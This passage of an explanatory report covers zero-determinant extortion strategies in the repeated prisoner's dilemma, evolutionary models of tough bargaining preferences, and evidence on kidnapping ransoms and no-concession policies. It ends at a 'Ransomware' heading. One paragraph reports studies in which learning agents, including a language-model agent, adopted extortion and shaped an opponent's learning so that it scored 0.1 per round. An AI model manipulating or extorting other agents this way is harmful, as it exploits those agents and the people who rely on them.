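Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that some strategies let one player fix a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does. They call these zero-determinant strategies because they make a determinant in the proof equal zero. An opponent can't change the relation by remembering more past rounds.

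### Fixing the relation between the scores

In one example, the extorter wants to gain three times as much as the victim, counting only points above the 1 that each would get if both always defected, so the extortion factor is three. The table shows how the extorter plays.

| Previous round | Extorter's gain over 1 | Three times the victim's gain over 1 | Difference | Extorter's chance of cooperating next |
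|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 6 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 | 12 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 4 | −3 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To set their probability of cooperating next, the extorter starts from their own last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and adds 1/26 of the difference between their own gain over mutual defection and three times the victim's. Over a long game these adjustments must average zero, because nobody can keep moving towards cooperation, or away from it, forever. The difference must therefore average zero too, so the extorter's average gain is three times the victim's. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) prove the general result this way in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*.

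If the victim always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The victim then averages 1.91 points per round and the extorter 3.73, which are 0.91 and 2.73 more than the 1 point each would get from mutual defection.

### Why the victim cooperates

Suppose the victim defects once while the extorter is cooperating, then goes back to cooperating. The victim gets 5 points in that round instead of 3. But the extorter's chance of cooperating in the next round falls from 11/13 to 1/2 and takes a while to recover, so the victim loses an average of about 2.5 points in later rounds. If the victim defects once while the extorter is defecting, the victim gains 1 point in that round and loses an average of about 1.9 later.

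Defecting more often lowers the victim's own score. A victim who cooperates at random in half the rounds averages 1.52, while the extorter averages 2.56. If the victim always defects, both average 1. The victim can raise their own score only by raising the extorter's by three times as much.

The extorter can't demand everything. As the extortion factor grows, the extorter's best possible score approaches 4.33 and the victim's falls towards 1, and a score of 1 gives the victim no reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson also simulated victims who changed their strategies in small steps, keeping the changes that raised their own scores, against an extorter with a factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the victim ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 to the extorter's 3.94.

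All this assumes that the extorter's strategy is fixed. If the extorter might change it, the game becomes an ultimatum, and the victim can refuse to cooperate until the extorter asks for less. Against an extorter who has set the strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing gains the victim nothing.

Press and Dyson also use "extortion" more loosely than this report has so far. A victim who gets 1.91 does better than under mutual defection, so if mutual defection is the default, the extorter is only driving a hard bargain. By the stricter definition, the strategy is extortion only if the two players would otherwise have cooperated.

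### Extorters against each other

Extorters don't take over populations in which people copy successful strategies, even though an extorter never scores less than their opponent in this game. The table shows why, giving the average scores of an extorter with a factor of 3 against different opponents, and what those opponents score against others like themselves.

| Opponent's strategy | Extorter's score | Opponent's score | Opponent's score against its own kind |
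|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same extortion | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two extorters each insist on gaining three times as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything. Extorters meet each other more often as they become more common. In a large population, win-stay, lose-shift players do better than extorters whatever the mix of the two, even though they lose every match against an extorter.

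In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) reached the same conclusion about a related strategy, which holds every opponent's score to 2. It beats win-stay, lose-shift by 2.45 to 2 in every match, but players using it score only 2 against each other. In simulations with 1,024 players, win-stay, lose-shift drove it out.

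Extorters score more against unconditional cooperators than those cooperators score against each other. With these payoffs, a population of only these two strategies would settle at about 44 per cent extorters. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that tit-for-tat players can always invade this mixture, and that either win-stay, lose-shift players or unconditional cooperators can then displace the tit-for-tat players.

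### Population size

Beating an opponent matters more in a very small population, because lowering the opponent's score also lowers the average that the extorter competes against. An extorter playing with two win-stay, lose-shift players averages 2.36, while each of them averages 2.23. With nine such players, the extorter still averages 2.36, but the others average 2.83. An extorter with an extortion factor of 3 loses this advantage once the population has more than four members.

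When Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund let simulated players adopt any strategy with a one-round memory, extortion did well only in populations of about ten or fewer. In larger populations, it mainly helped cooperation start. Extorters do as well as defectors in a population of defectors, so they can spread there by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift players can then replace them.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied what replaces extortion. They identified a "generous" group of zero-determinant strategies, whose users always cooperate with each other. If the opponent defects, both players score less than they would under full cooperation, but the generous player falls further short, so it never outscores an opponent. Yet 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players that began with extortion strategies evolved towards generosity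 on average. When players could use any strategy with a one-round memory, populations spent over 100 times longer near the most stable generous strategies than they would have by chance.

In a population of N players, a generous strategy is stable only if the opponent's shortfall is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) of the generous player's. This minimum is 58 per cent in a population of ten and about 51 per cent in a population of 100. If players forgive more than this, less cooperative strategies can spread.

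### Two exceptions

Extorters can avoid playing each other if they belong to a separate population from their victims, such as rulers and subjects, or animals and the microbes that live inside them. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion can then last in large populations if the extorters' population adapts more slowly. The faster side learns to cooperate, while the slower side keeps its strategy and, in their example, gets more than 90 per cent of the surplus. If the extorters adapted too quickly, they would start to defect in every round to exploit their newly cooperative partners, who would then stop cooperating.

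Extorters could also recognise each other. Adami and Hintze consider players who cooperate with their own kind and use a zero-determinant strategy against everyone else. These players take over a population of players who always defect if they start as more than 20 per cent of it. By the same method, extorters with an extortion factor of 3 who cooperated with each other would beat win-stay, lose-shift players once they made up more than 29 per cent of the population. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because other players would evolve ways to counter the recognition, such as copying the sign that extorters use.

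### People against extortionate programs

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports a test of the theory on 60 first-year biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program that was strongly extortionate (with a factor of 3), mildly extortionate, mildly generous or strongly generous. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that they were playing against a program.

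The extortionate programs earned more than their opponents, as the theory predicts. The strongly extortionate one earned 19.2 cents a round, while its opponents earned about 13. But the strongly generous program earned 23.7 cents, and its opponents about 28. The generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones, because students cooperated with them in 67.7 per cent of rounds and with the extortionate ones in 34.2 per cent. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated.

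These students lost 1.1 cents a round for each 10 per cent less that they cooperated with the strong extorter, while the program lost 2.9 cents. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski interpret the reduced cooperation as costly punishment, and more than half the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. But students also cooperated far more often after the other player cooperated (81 per cent of the time) than after a defection (22 per cent), so some of them may only have been returning what they got, without noticing the extortion.

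Whether people refuse extortion depends on who they think their opponent is. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students, using the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs. They varied the number of rounds (60 or 500) and whether students knew they were playing a computer. Extortion came out ahead only when students knew this and played 500 rounds. It then earned 2.94 points a round (3.13 in the last 60 rounds), compared with 2.26 for generosity. When students didn't know, generosity did better even over 500 rounds. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. People may also find it easier to give in to an opponent that can't learn from their refusal.

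### When people do the extorting

People can also extort each other, but usually only under special conditions. Becks and Milinski, in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, found that players used extortion only when whoever outscored their partner received a bonus. Such a bonus makes relative scores matter, as they do in a small population.

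In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power than their partners. In the version that allowed partners to be replaced, 13 of the 29 stronger players behaved extortionately. They earned 27.1 cents a round, 5 cents more than stronger players who didn't, while their partners earned 6 cents less than the partners of non-extorters.

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a different game, in which only one of the two roles allows extortion. A player in that role can defect in, for example, one round in four, and the other player still does best by always cooperating. Each round paired different people. When the potential victims could see how often a player had cooperated, 34 per cent of the potential extorters earned more than they would have from full cooperation,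 and 59 per cent did so when players chose their strategies in advance. When the victims could see only the player's last move, none did. An extorter needs a visible record because a single defection looks the same whether the player defects a quarter of the time or always.

People may also prefer to have an extorter on their side. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes an experiment in which groups elected representatives to play for them. Voters tended to choose representatives who got other groups to contribute while their own group contributed less. This is some evidence that people might choose successors who are harder to exploit, though the voters were choosing someone to bargain for them, not to inherit their money.

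### Who adapts to whom

Press and Dyson's result depends on the extorter keeping a fixed strategy while the victim adapts. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reverse these roles. They describe "unbending" strategies, which include generous zero-determinant strategies. If the victim keeps to one of these, an extorter who wants the highest score does best by offering an even split.

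The strongly generous program from the German experiment shows how this works. Its opponent always falls short of 3 points by a third as much as the program does. An extorter with a factor of 2 scores 2.6 against it, and one with a factor of 3 scores 2.5, but a player who asks for an equal share scores 3. The extorter still outscores the program, which gets only 1.5 against a factor of 3, but larger demands leave the extorter with less. The player who can't or won't adapt therefore has the advantage, like the driver whose car has no steering wheel.

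Chen and Fu also found that extorters, who are normally certain of an advantage over a single opponent, can lose matches if the two players' combined payoff is lower when only one defects than when both do.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that agents trained to influence how their opponents learn arrived at zero-determinant extortion without being shown it. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that such agents adopted strategies close to Press and Dyson's when paired with simple learners. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent built on a language model averaged 3.96 points a round while its opponent averaged 0.1. The opponent would have scored more by always defecting, so it wasn't making a best reply to extortion, and it played badly because the other agent had taught it to.

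### Strategies, values and the case of C and K

All the players in the theoretical models want as many points as possible for themselves, and they differ only in how they try to get them. Selection for generous strategies in these models therefore doesn't favor kindness, since even a completely callous player in a large population would do well to copy a generous strategy. The human players may have differed in what they valued, and a concern for fairness seems to have made people harder to extort.

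Extortion may still succeed in the long run, despite these models. Extorters fail in large populations mainly because they do badly against each other, and the callous agents in the earlier examples wouldn't. C can threaten K with suffering, but two agents like C can't threaten each other this way, so neither loses anything when they meet. C has the same advantage as extorters who recognise their own kind, but doesn't need a sign that others could imitate.

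K could still stop C by refusing, since C would use up resources each time it carried out its threat. An extorter that copies whatever works would soon stop making threats, but one that left a fixed strategy in place would continue until its resources ran out.

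## Hard bargainers in models of evolving preferences

In the models of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every player wanted points, so selection could only change how players tried to get them. Testing whether extortion favours callous values requires a model in which players want different things. Economists have built such models since 1992, when Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach.

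In these models, people's preferences determine what they do, what they do determines their material success, and their success determines which preferences become more common. A hot temper will spread if it makes people richer, even if they never think about money when they get angry.

Success can spread a preference in several ways. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, mention that successful people may raise more children with the same preferences, attract more imitators, or take part in a larger share of economic life. The last is closest to Bob's case.

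### An ultimatum game over ten units

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide 10 units of money with a responder. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who wants only money will accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who knows this offers almost nothing. If the proposer knows that the responder will reject anything below m, the best offer is m, and the proposer keeps 10 − m.

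Very different preferences can make a responder reject low offers.

| Responder | How the responder counts an offer | Smallest offer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Each unit counts as 1 | Almost nothing |
| Fair-minded | Each unit counts as 1, minus 4.5 for every unit by which the proposer gets more | 4.5 |
| Spiteful | Each unit counts as 1, minus 1.5 for every unit the proposer gets | 6 |
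| Indifferent to money | Each unit counts as 0.2, minus 1 for the indignity of accepting | 5 |

The fair-minded responder objects to getting less than the proposer but not to getting more, so however strong this feeling is, it never leads to rejecting an even split. A spiteful enough responder would reject even an offer of 9. Responders who are indifferent to money needn't be proud or aggressive to refuse an offer. They have little to lose, so a mild dislike of being pushed around is enough.

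Suppose that everyone can see everyone else's preferences and plays each role equally often. In a selfish population, people get nearly 10 units as proposers and almost nothing as responders, an average of 5. A fair-minded newcomer also gets nearly 10 as a proposer but 4.5 as a responder, an average of 7.25, so the taste for rejecting low offers spreads. Once everyone has it, the average is 5 again, but a person without it would average only 2.75.

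### When two stubborn people meet

Spite does even better at first. A spiteful newcomer to a selfish population gets 6 as a responder and averages 8 across both roles. But two spiteful people can never agree, because each insists on at least 6 of the 10 units. Spite therefore stops spreading when about 60 per cent of the population is spiteful. At that point, 36 per cent of meetings end with nothing for either side, and everyone averages 3.2. If spiteful people insisted on 9 units, 81 per cent of meetings would fail.

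*On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (Poulsen, 2003) reaches a similarly bleak result in a different game, where both sides make demands and get nothing if the demands are incompatible. Tough behaviour survives, and bargainers may waste almost all of what they could have shared.

Fair-minded people avoid this, since each will accept 4.5. If everyone is fair-minded, a spiteful newcomer never reaches a deal, because 6 and 4.5 add up to more than 10, and a selfish newcomer earns too little. A fair-minded population can therefore keep both out. But if a few fair-minded people joined the mixture of spiteful and selfish people, they would average 2.9 units, while everyone else gets 3.2. Which preference wins depends partly on which one was common at the start.

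*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) compares obstinate people, who make the same demand of everyone, with flexible people, who work out what the other side will demand and adapt to it. If everyone knows how much there is to share, selection favours obstinate people who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split.

The equal split may be less secure than this suggests. When a flexible person meets someone who insists on 5 units, both get 5, so selection doesn't remove flexible people, and their numbers can grow by chance. Someone who demands 8 units gets them only from flexible people, but does better on average than someone who insists on 5 once more than five-eighths of the population is flexible. This may help explain why Dawid and Dermietzel (2006), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm*, saw long departures from the equal split when they simulated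 these strategies with imitation and random change.

Uncertainty also helps flexible people. If there turn out to be only 4 units to share, two people who each insist on 5 will get nothing, while two flexible people can take 2 each. Ellingsen found that flexible people survive when the amount to be shared is uncertain enough. But their flexibility lets greedy people survive too, and bargaining breaks down when two greedy people meet and demand too much.

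### How much toughness is best

Between selfishness and extreme spite there may be a best degree of toughness. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) starts from two findings of experimental psychology. People demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, and they judge fairness in their own favour. Both findings suggest that people become tougher when they have to stand up to someone else.

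A simplified example shows how this could be an advantage. A buyer will pay up to 12 units for an object and makes a single offer. The object's value to the seller is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 12, and only the seller knows it. A tough seller acts as though the object were worth more to them than it is. The buyer can see how tough the seller is and makes the most profitable offer.

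| How much the seller overvalues the object | Buyer's offer | Chance of a sale | Seller's average real gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 33% | 2 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 10 | 17% | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 12 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Sellers who overvalue the object by 4 sell it less often but at a better price, and on average they gain a third more than sellers who value it correctly. Sellers who overvalue it by 8 lose so many sales that their toughness gives them no advantage. Heifetz and Segev show that, under a class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough.

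The seller gains an extra half unit but the buyer loses 1.67 units, so together they are worse off. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) describes the same trade-off in conflicts between states, where being "irrationally" tough wins better bargains but leads to more conflict, which leaves both sides worse off.

### Why some distortion almost always pays

Heifetz and colleagues ask how general these results are. They compare people whose preferences match their material interests with people whose preferences are slightly distorted, for example by altruism, spite, overconfidence or concern for status. For almost every kind of distortion, in almost every game they consider, having some of it makes a person materially better off, provided that others can see it and respond.

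The argument compares two effects of slightly distorting someone's preferences. If they are already making the choice that is best for them, changing it very slightly hardly hurts them, just as a step sideways at the top of a hill hardly changes one's height. But other people may respond to the change, and their response usually has a larger effect. A little altruism might make others behave better or worse towards the altruist. If it makes them behave worse, a little spite will make them behave better. Either way, people with undistorted preferences don't come to dominate the population.

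In one example, two players each choose how much to do. Each earns x(100 − x − y/2), where x is their own amount and y is the other's. This could describe two firms whose products compete. If y/2 is added instead of subtracted, the two are more like partners who make each other's work more productive. The table shows what happens when one player is selfish and the other puts a weight of plus or minus 10 per cent on the selfish player's earnings.

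| Player | Earnings as a competitor | Earnings as a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly altruistic | 1,594 | 4,457 |
| Selfish | 1,600 | 4,444 |
| Slightly spiteful | 1,604 | 4,427 |

When an altruistic partner works a little harder, a selfish partner responds by working harder too, but when a spiteful competitor produces a little more, the rival responds by producing less. Whether selection favours altruism or spite therefore depends on which kind of interaction is more common. In a society of partners, selection would favour altruism without anyone intending it.

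Heifetz and colleagues work out how overconfidence evolves in the same game. Competitors end up acting as though the 100 were about 105. One overconfident competitor earns 1,607 against an accurate rival, but if both are overconfident, each earns only 1,551. Partners become more overconfident than competitors, acting as though the 100 were 109, and each then earns 4,628. So a distortion that spreads can make the whole population richer or poorer.

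The general result covers only games in which people can adjust their choices gradually, such as how much to produce or what price to ask. A slight distortion may change nothing if the only options are pressing a button or leaving it alone, so the theorem doesn't cover Alice's threat. It also doesn't cover repeated games, because they usually have many equilibria and a small change in preferences doesn't determine which one people will play. Where the theorem does apply, it shows that selection won't eliminate all distortions, but not which ones will survive.

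### What other people can see

A taste for rejecting low offers helps a responder only if it changes the offer. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example can't tell tough sellers from others and offers 6 to everyone. A seller who overvalues the object by 4 will then sell only if it is really worth 2 or less. This seller loses sales without getting a higher price, and so gains 0.83 units on average instead of 1.5.

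*Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, focuses on whether people can observe each other's preferences. If nobody can, selection favours people who behave as though they cared only about their material payoffs. Poulsen likewise found that selection in the ultimatum game eliminates tough responders unless proposers can directly observe that these responders will reject low offers.

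It is less clear how much people need to see of each other's preferences. In the example with two competitors, the distortion shrinks roughly in proportion to how often they see each other's preferences. Overconfidence of 5.3 falls to 2.6 if they see them half the time and to 0.5 if they see them one time in ten, and disappears only if they never do. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya had found that even a rare signal could upset an otherwise stable population if it fully revealed what someone wanted. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that an almost uninformative signal doesn't have this effect, however often people receive it. The clarity of a signal can therefore matter more than its frequency.

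People would also gain by looking tough without being tough. Heifetz and colleagues add a cost of faking to the two-competitor example and find that everyone exaggerates. With a moderate cost, the competitors' real bias is about 4.2 and they display one of 5.3. If faking cost nothing, nobody would believe the displays and the advantage of the bias would disappear.

People might also reject low offers for reasons unrelated to what they want. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) argue that people learn to play the ultimatum game by trial and error, and that responders learn less precisely than proposers. A proposer who offers 1 unit of 10 and is refused loses 9, while the responder loses only 1. Proposers may therefore learn to make generous offers before responders learn to accept low ones. On this account, selection or learning changes habits but not values. Van Schoor (2025), in *Evolutionary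 Models of the Ultimatum Game*, confirms that such models can sustain relatively equal offers and the rejection of low ones, but questions whether people learn as the models assume.

### Anger and honour

If toughness has to be visible, people need a way to show it that others can't easily copy. The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions do this. Anger makes people do things that aren't worth the trouble, such as spending a day in court over a small debt, and people who know that someone has a temper are less likely to cheat them. A sense of honour works the same way if it makes a person too ashamed to let an insult pass. Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* makes a similar case.

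Frank thought emotions were hard to fake because the body displays them automatically. People blush when they lie, and their muscles tense and their breathing quickens when they are angry. Someone who could control these reactions could lie without being caught, but might also react more slowly to a predator. The ability to fake would therefore have a drawback, as in the model with two competitors.

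*An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Guth, 1995) applies the indirect approach to revenge. Retaliation can't undo the harm already done, so a person who cares only about material payoffs won't retaliate. But others have less reason to harm a person who is inclined to retaliate, so that inclination can spread.

*The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* reports an experiment in which proposers in an ultimatum game saw a written demand along with a film clip of an angry or a neutral face. When the demand was for 70 per cent of the money, which proposers had reason to doubt the responder would insist on, they offered more if the face was angry. When the demand was for an even split, which was already believable, the face made no difference. This is what we would expect if anger makes doubtful threats believable, though the experiment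 doesn't show how anger evolved.

Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, review the theory and the experiments that test it, and treat both smiles and scowls as credible messages. *Credible Threats* (2025) offers a theory in which spoken threats work through people's beliefs and emotions, and so can have large effects where the standard analysis predicts none.

Anger can help an extorter as well as a victim. If Alice were known to get so angry at a refusal that she would happily spend $500 on mistreating animals in revenge, Bob would have to take her threat seriously. If Bob were known to get so angry at blackmail that he would never pay, Alice would have no reason to threaten him. If both have such tempers and neither knows about the other's, Alice makes the threat, Bob refuses, and she mistreats the animals.

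### Recognising one's own kind

Tough populations waste resources on failed deals, so newcomers who are tough only with outsiders can do better. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes newcomers who treat the existing population the way its members treat each other, but cooperate among themselves. In a spiteful population, such newcomers would insist on 6 units from outsiders and split evenly with each other. They would do better than the people they imitated, so the spiteful population isn't stable.

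This undermines many of the earlier conclusions that preferences about how others fare, including spite, can survive selection. But recognising one's own kind and treating them differently is more complicated than wanting something and pursuing it. If learning and using a more complicated rule takes extra resources, as growing and feeding a larger brain does for an animal, the simpler preferences might still survive.

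### From toughness to callousness

In all these models, selection favours a visible willingness to bear a loss. That willingness can come from fairness, spite or indifference. Selfish responders are callous in the strict sense that they give no weight to anyone else's loss, yet they do worst in the ultimatum game. They get almost nothing because everyone knows they will accept anything.

In the example with C and K, K would give up 40 units to prevent a harm, and C demands 15. K could become immune to this demand by caring so little about the harm that preventing it was worth less than 15 units. K could also go on caring as much as ever but hate giving in so much that paying felt at least as bad as losing another 25 units. Both changes make K refuse, so the demand selects equally for both.

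The models of toughness suggest that a hidden dislike of giving in would soon disappear, but K's situation is different. A responder who rejects an offer loses the units on offer, and a warbler that rejects a cowbird's egg may lose its own young. If K refuses and C carries out the threat, K still has all 50 of its units. Refusing doesn't reduce K's material success, so selection favours it even if C can't see it coming. Threats against K's savings or health would be different, because K could then lose a lot by refusing if C hadn't foreseen the refusal.

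Extortion becomes unprofitable as refusal spreads. Suppose C is vengeful enough to carry out its threats, gains 15 units from each K that pays and loses 10 on each that refuses. C's vengefulness is then profitable only while fewer than 60 per cent of the Ks refuse. Above that share, extorters lose resources and become rarer, which reduces the pressure on K to change. People who would pay might then become more common again by chance, making extortion profitable once more, in a cycle like that of the mafia parasites and their hosts.

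Whether K's kind ends up less caring or more stubborn therefore depends on what else these traits do. Compassion can be an advantage in partnerships, as the small gain from altruism showed, and a less caring kind would lose that advantage everywhere. A hot temper can lead to pointless fights. The change with the fewest drawbacks might be one that appears only under pressure. Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004), in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, describe negotiators who come to value things differently during a negotiation than outside it. Such a person could be unmoved by threats while bargaining and still spend their money on animals afterwards.

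## Kidnapping and ransomware: the record of refusing to pay

K could refuse C's demand and keep all 50 of its units, but the harm it cared about would still happen. Kidnappers exploit the same kind of concern when they demand a ransom for someone whom a family, company or government wants back. Some governments have tried to remove the reward by refusing to pay ransoms or by stopping families from paying.

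### Italy freezes the family's money

From the late 1960s to the mid-1990s, gangs in Italy kidnapped hundreds of people for ransom. Many of the gangs belonged to the ’Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, and others were Sardinian. In March 1991, parliament passed Law 82, which required magistrates to freeze the assets of kidnap victims and their close families, a step that had previously been optional. According to The Irish Times' *The ransom option*, the law also made it a crime to try to negotiate with the kidnappers.

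The same article gives official figures of 631 people kidnapped between 1969 and 1991, and 38 in the six or so years after that, so the average fell from about 28 a year to about six. Most of the fall came before the law. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, Barbieri and Mete (2021) compiled a database from police records and earlier books. It shows an average of 46 kidnappings a year from 1974 to 1984, but only ten a year from 1985 to 1994.

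A common explanation for the decline of kidnapping in Italy is that the gangs moved into the drugs trade, which was more profitable and less risky. Barbieri and Mete think this is part of the answer, but put more weight on politics and policing. When kidnapping was at its peak, Italy had so much other violence that the public took little notice. In the late 1980s, about ten thousand people demonstrated in Turin for the release of a kidnapped boy. In 1989, the mother of Cesare Casella, another victim, appeared in chains in the main square of a Calabrian town. The governing parties began to fear losing votes. Armed officers killed all four members of a gang at Luino before they could carry out a kidnapping, and parliament took away prison privileges from kidnappers who didn't cooperate with the police.

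This explains the end of the kidnapping era better than the start of its decline, because kidnappings had already dropped before the crowds came out. Barbieri and Mete also think that families, and probably the state itself, went on paying after 1991. If so, the law never fully removed the reward for kidnapping.

The Casella case shows why a family might regret paying. The kidnappers first asked for eight billion lire, then lowered their demand to one billion, which the family paid. The kidnappers called this a first instalment and asked for two billion more, and later for five. They held Casella for 743 days, until he escaped.

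*Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) studies 134 Sardinian kidnappings between 1960 and 2010 in which the victim survived. In its model, a family can offer more as time passes, and the kidnappers hold the victim until the extra money is no longer worth the risk of being caught or of the victim escaping or dying. Freezing the family's assets should shorten kidnappings, because it limits how much the offer can grow. After 1991, kidnappings became rarer and split into two kinds. Some ended within days, perhaps because the kidnappers wanted their money before a magistrate could freeze the assets. The others lasted about 200 days on average, perhaps because the family had to borrow from friends in secret.

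The evidence for this is thin. Only about 17 of the 134 kidnappings came after the law, and the law seems to shorten kidnappings only if we assume they would otherwise have kept getting longer. The estimated effect on the number of very short kidnappings is almost exactly zero, although Detotto and colleagues treat it as significant.

Kidnappers held Giuseppe Soffiantini, a textile manufacturer, for 237 days and cut off part of each of his ears. According to The Independent's *Hostage freed*, they asked for ten billion lire and got five billion despite the law.

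Ransoms may also have had a lasting effect on who held power. Historians cited by Barbieri and Mete say the ’Ndrangheta spent ransom money on vehicles and equipment to compete for public building contracts, and later used its earnings to enter the international drugs trade. This is one of the few real cases that fit the middle steps of the selection argument, in which extortion moves resources to callous people, who use them to gain further influence. But the gangs had other income, so it is hard to say how much the ransoms mattered.

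### Governments that refuse

The United States has refused to make concessions to terrorists holding hostages since 1973. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, describes the policy's origins. In 1969, guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the American ambassador, and the Brazilian government released 15 prisoners to get him back. The next year it released 40 for the German ambassador, and it later released 70 for the Swiss one. Then, in March 1973, terrorists took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had killed Robert Kennedy. Answering a question at a press conference, President Nixon said that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists killed two Americans and a Belgian hours later, and Nixon's answer became general policy.

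The policy binds only the American government. Families and companies can pay, and the United States has often let other governments make concessions to free Americans.

In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) estimate how far concessions encourage more kidnapping. They compare the United States and Britain, which say they never pay, with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries that reportedly pay, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They then look for points at which the rate of kidnappings changed. They conclude that kidnappers' successes in negotiations led to 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more in 1978–2013.

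The table shows how often kidnappers got a concession, according to the figures that Jenkins takes from their work.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The gap between countries that pay and countries that refuse is smaller than their reputations suggest. Since 2001, kidnappers have received something in about one in ten cases involving Americans and about one in four involving people from the ten paying countries.

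Jenkins doubts that the American policy deters kidnappers. They may not know about it, or may not believe it, especially since the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to free hostages in Lebanon. They may also want something other than a ransom from Washington, such as publicity, a ransom from the victim's employer, or a concession from the local government. Jenkins uses a database that lists 356 Americans, 149 Britons, 143 French people and 108 Germans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. The two countries with the clearest policies of refusal come first and second. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a study by the American think tank New America, also finds no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage.

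These findings conflict less than they seem to. The number of Americans kidnapped depends on how many live and work in dangerous places, and on how much the kidnappers dislike the United States. Americans could therefore be the most frequent victims and still be kidnapped less often than they would be if their government paid. Brandt and colleagues' method is better suited to detecting such an effect, because it follows each group of countries over time. But concessions and kidnappings could rise together for some other reason. Jenkins points out that many of the kidnappers after 2001 belonged to al-Qaeda and worked in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. Kidnappers may not know a victim's nationality until afterwards.

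The Council on Foreign Relations mentions evidence that kidnappers are less interested in Americans than in Europeans, but calls it largely anecdotal. Jenkins thinks the evidence that paying encourages kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing prevents it, though he admits to being "on soft ground". He concludes that whether the police catch the kidnappers matters most. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon there because kidnappers usually go to prison.

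### What refusal costs the captives

Refusing to pay seems to affect what happens to hostages. New America studied 1,185 Westerners taken hostage abroad since 2001 by terrorists, militants and pirates. Among those held by jihadist groups, 81 per cent of hostages from the European Union (not counting Britain) went free, compared with 33 per cent of Britons and 25 per cent of Americans. The Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria. It murdered three of the four Americans it held there, and the fourth died in captivity.

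Policy does not explain all of this difference. Jihadists had other reasons to kill Americans and Britons, whose countries were fighting them in Iraq and Afghanistan. Jenkins cites a study from West Point, the American military academy, which found that jihadist groups killed 32 per cent of their British hostages and other kidnappers killed 6 per cent. The British government's policy was the same towards both groups, although private parties may have paid the other kidnappers more often.

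France is a better test, because it changed its policy. In 2010, President Sarkozy decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French hostages who died in the period New America studied, 12 died after the change. But five of the 12 died in rescue attempts or were killed in revenge for a raid or a threatened raid, so their deaths resulted from using force rather than from refusing to pay. France also kept paying in some cases, including to the Islamic State in 2014.

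### Ransomware

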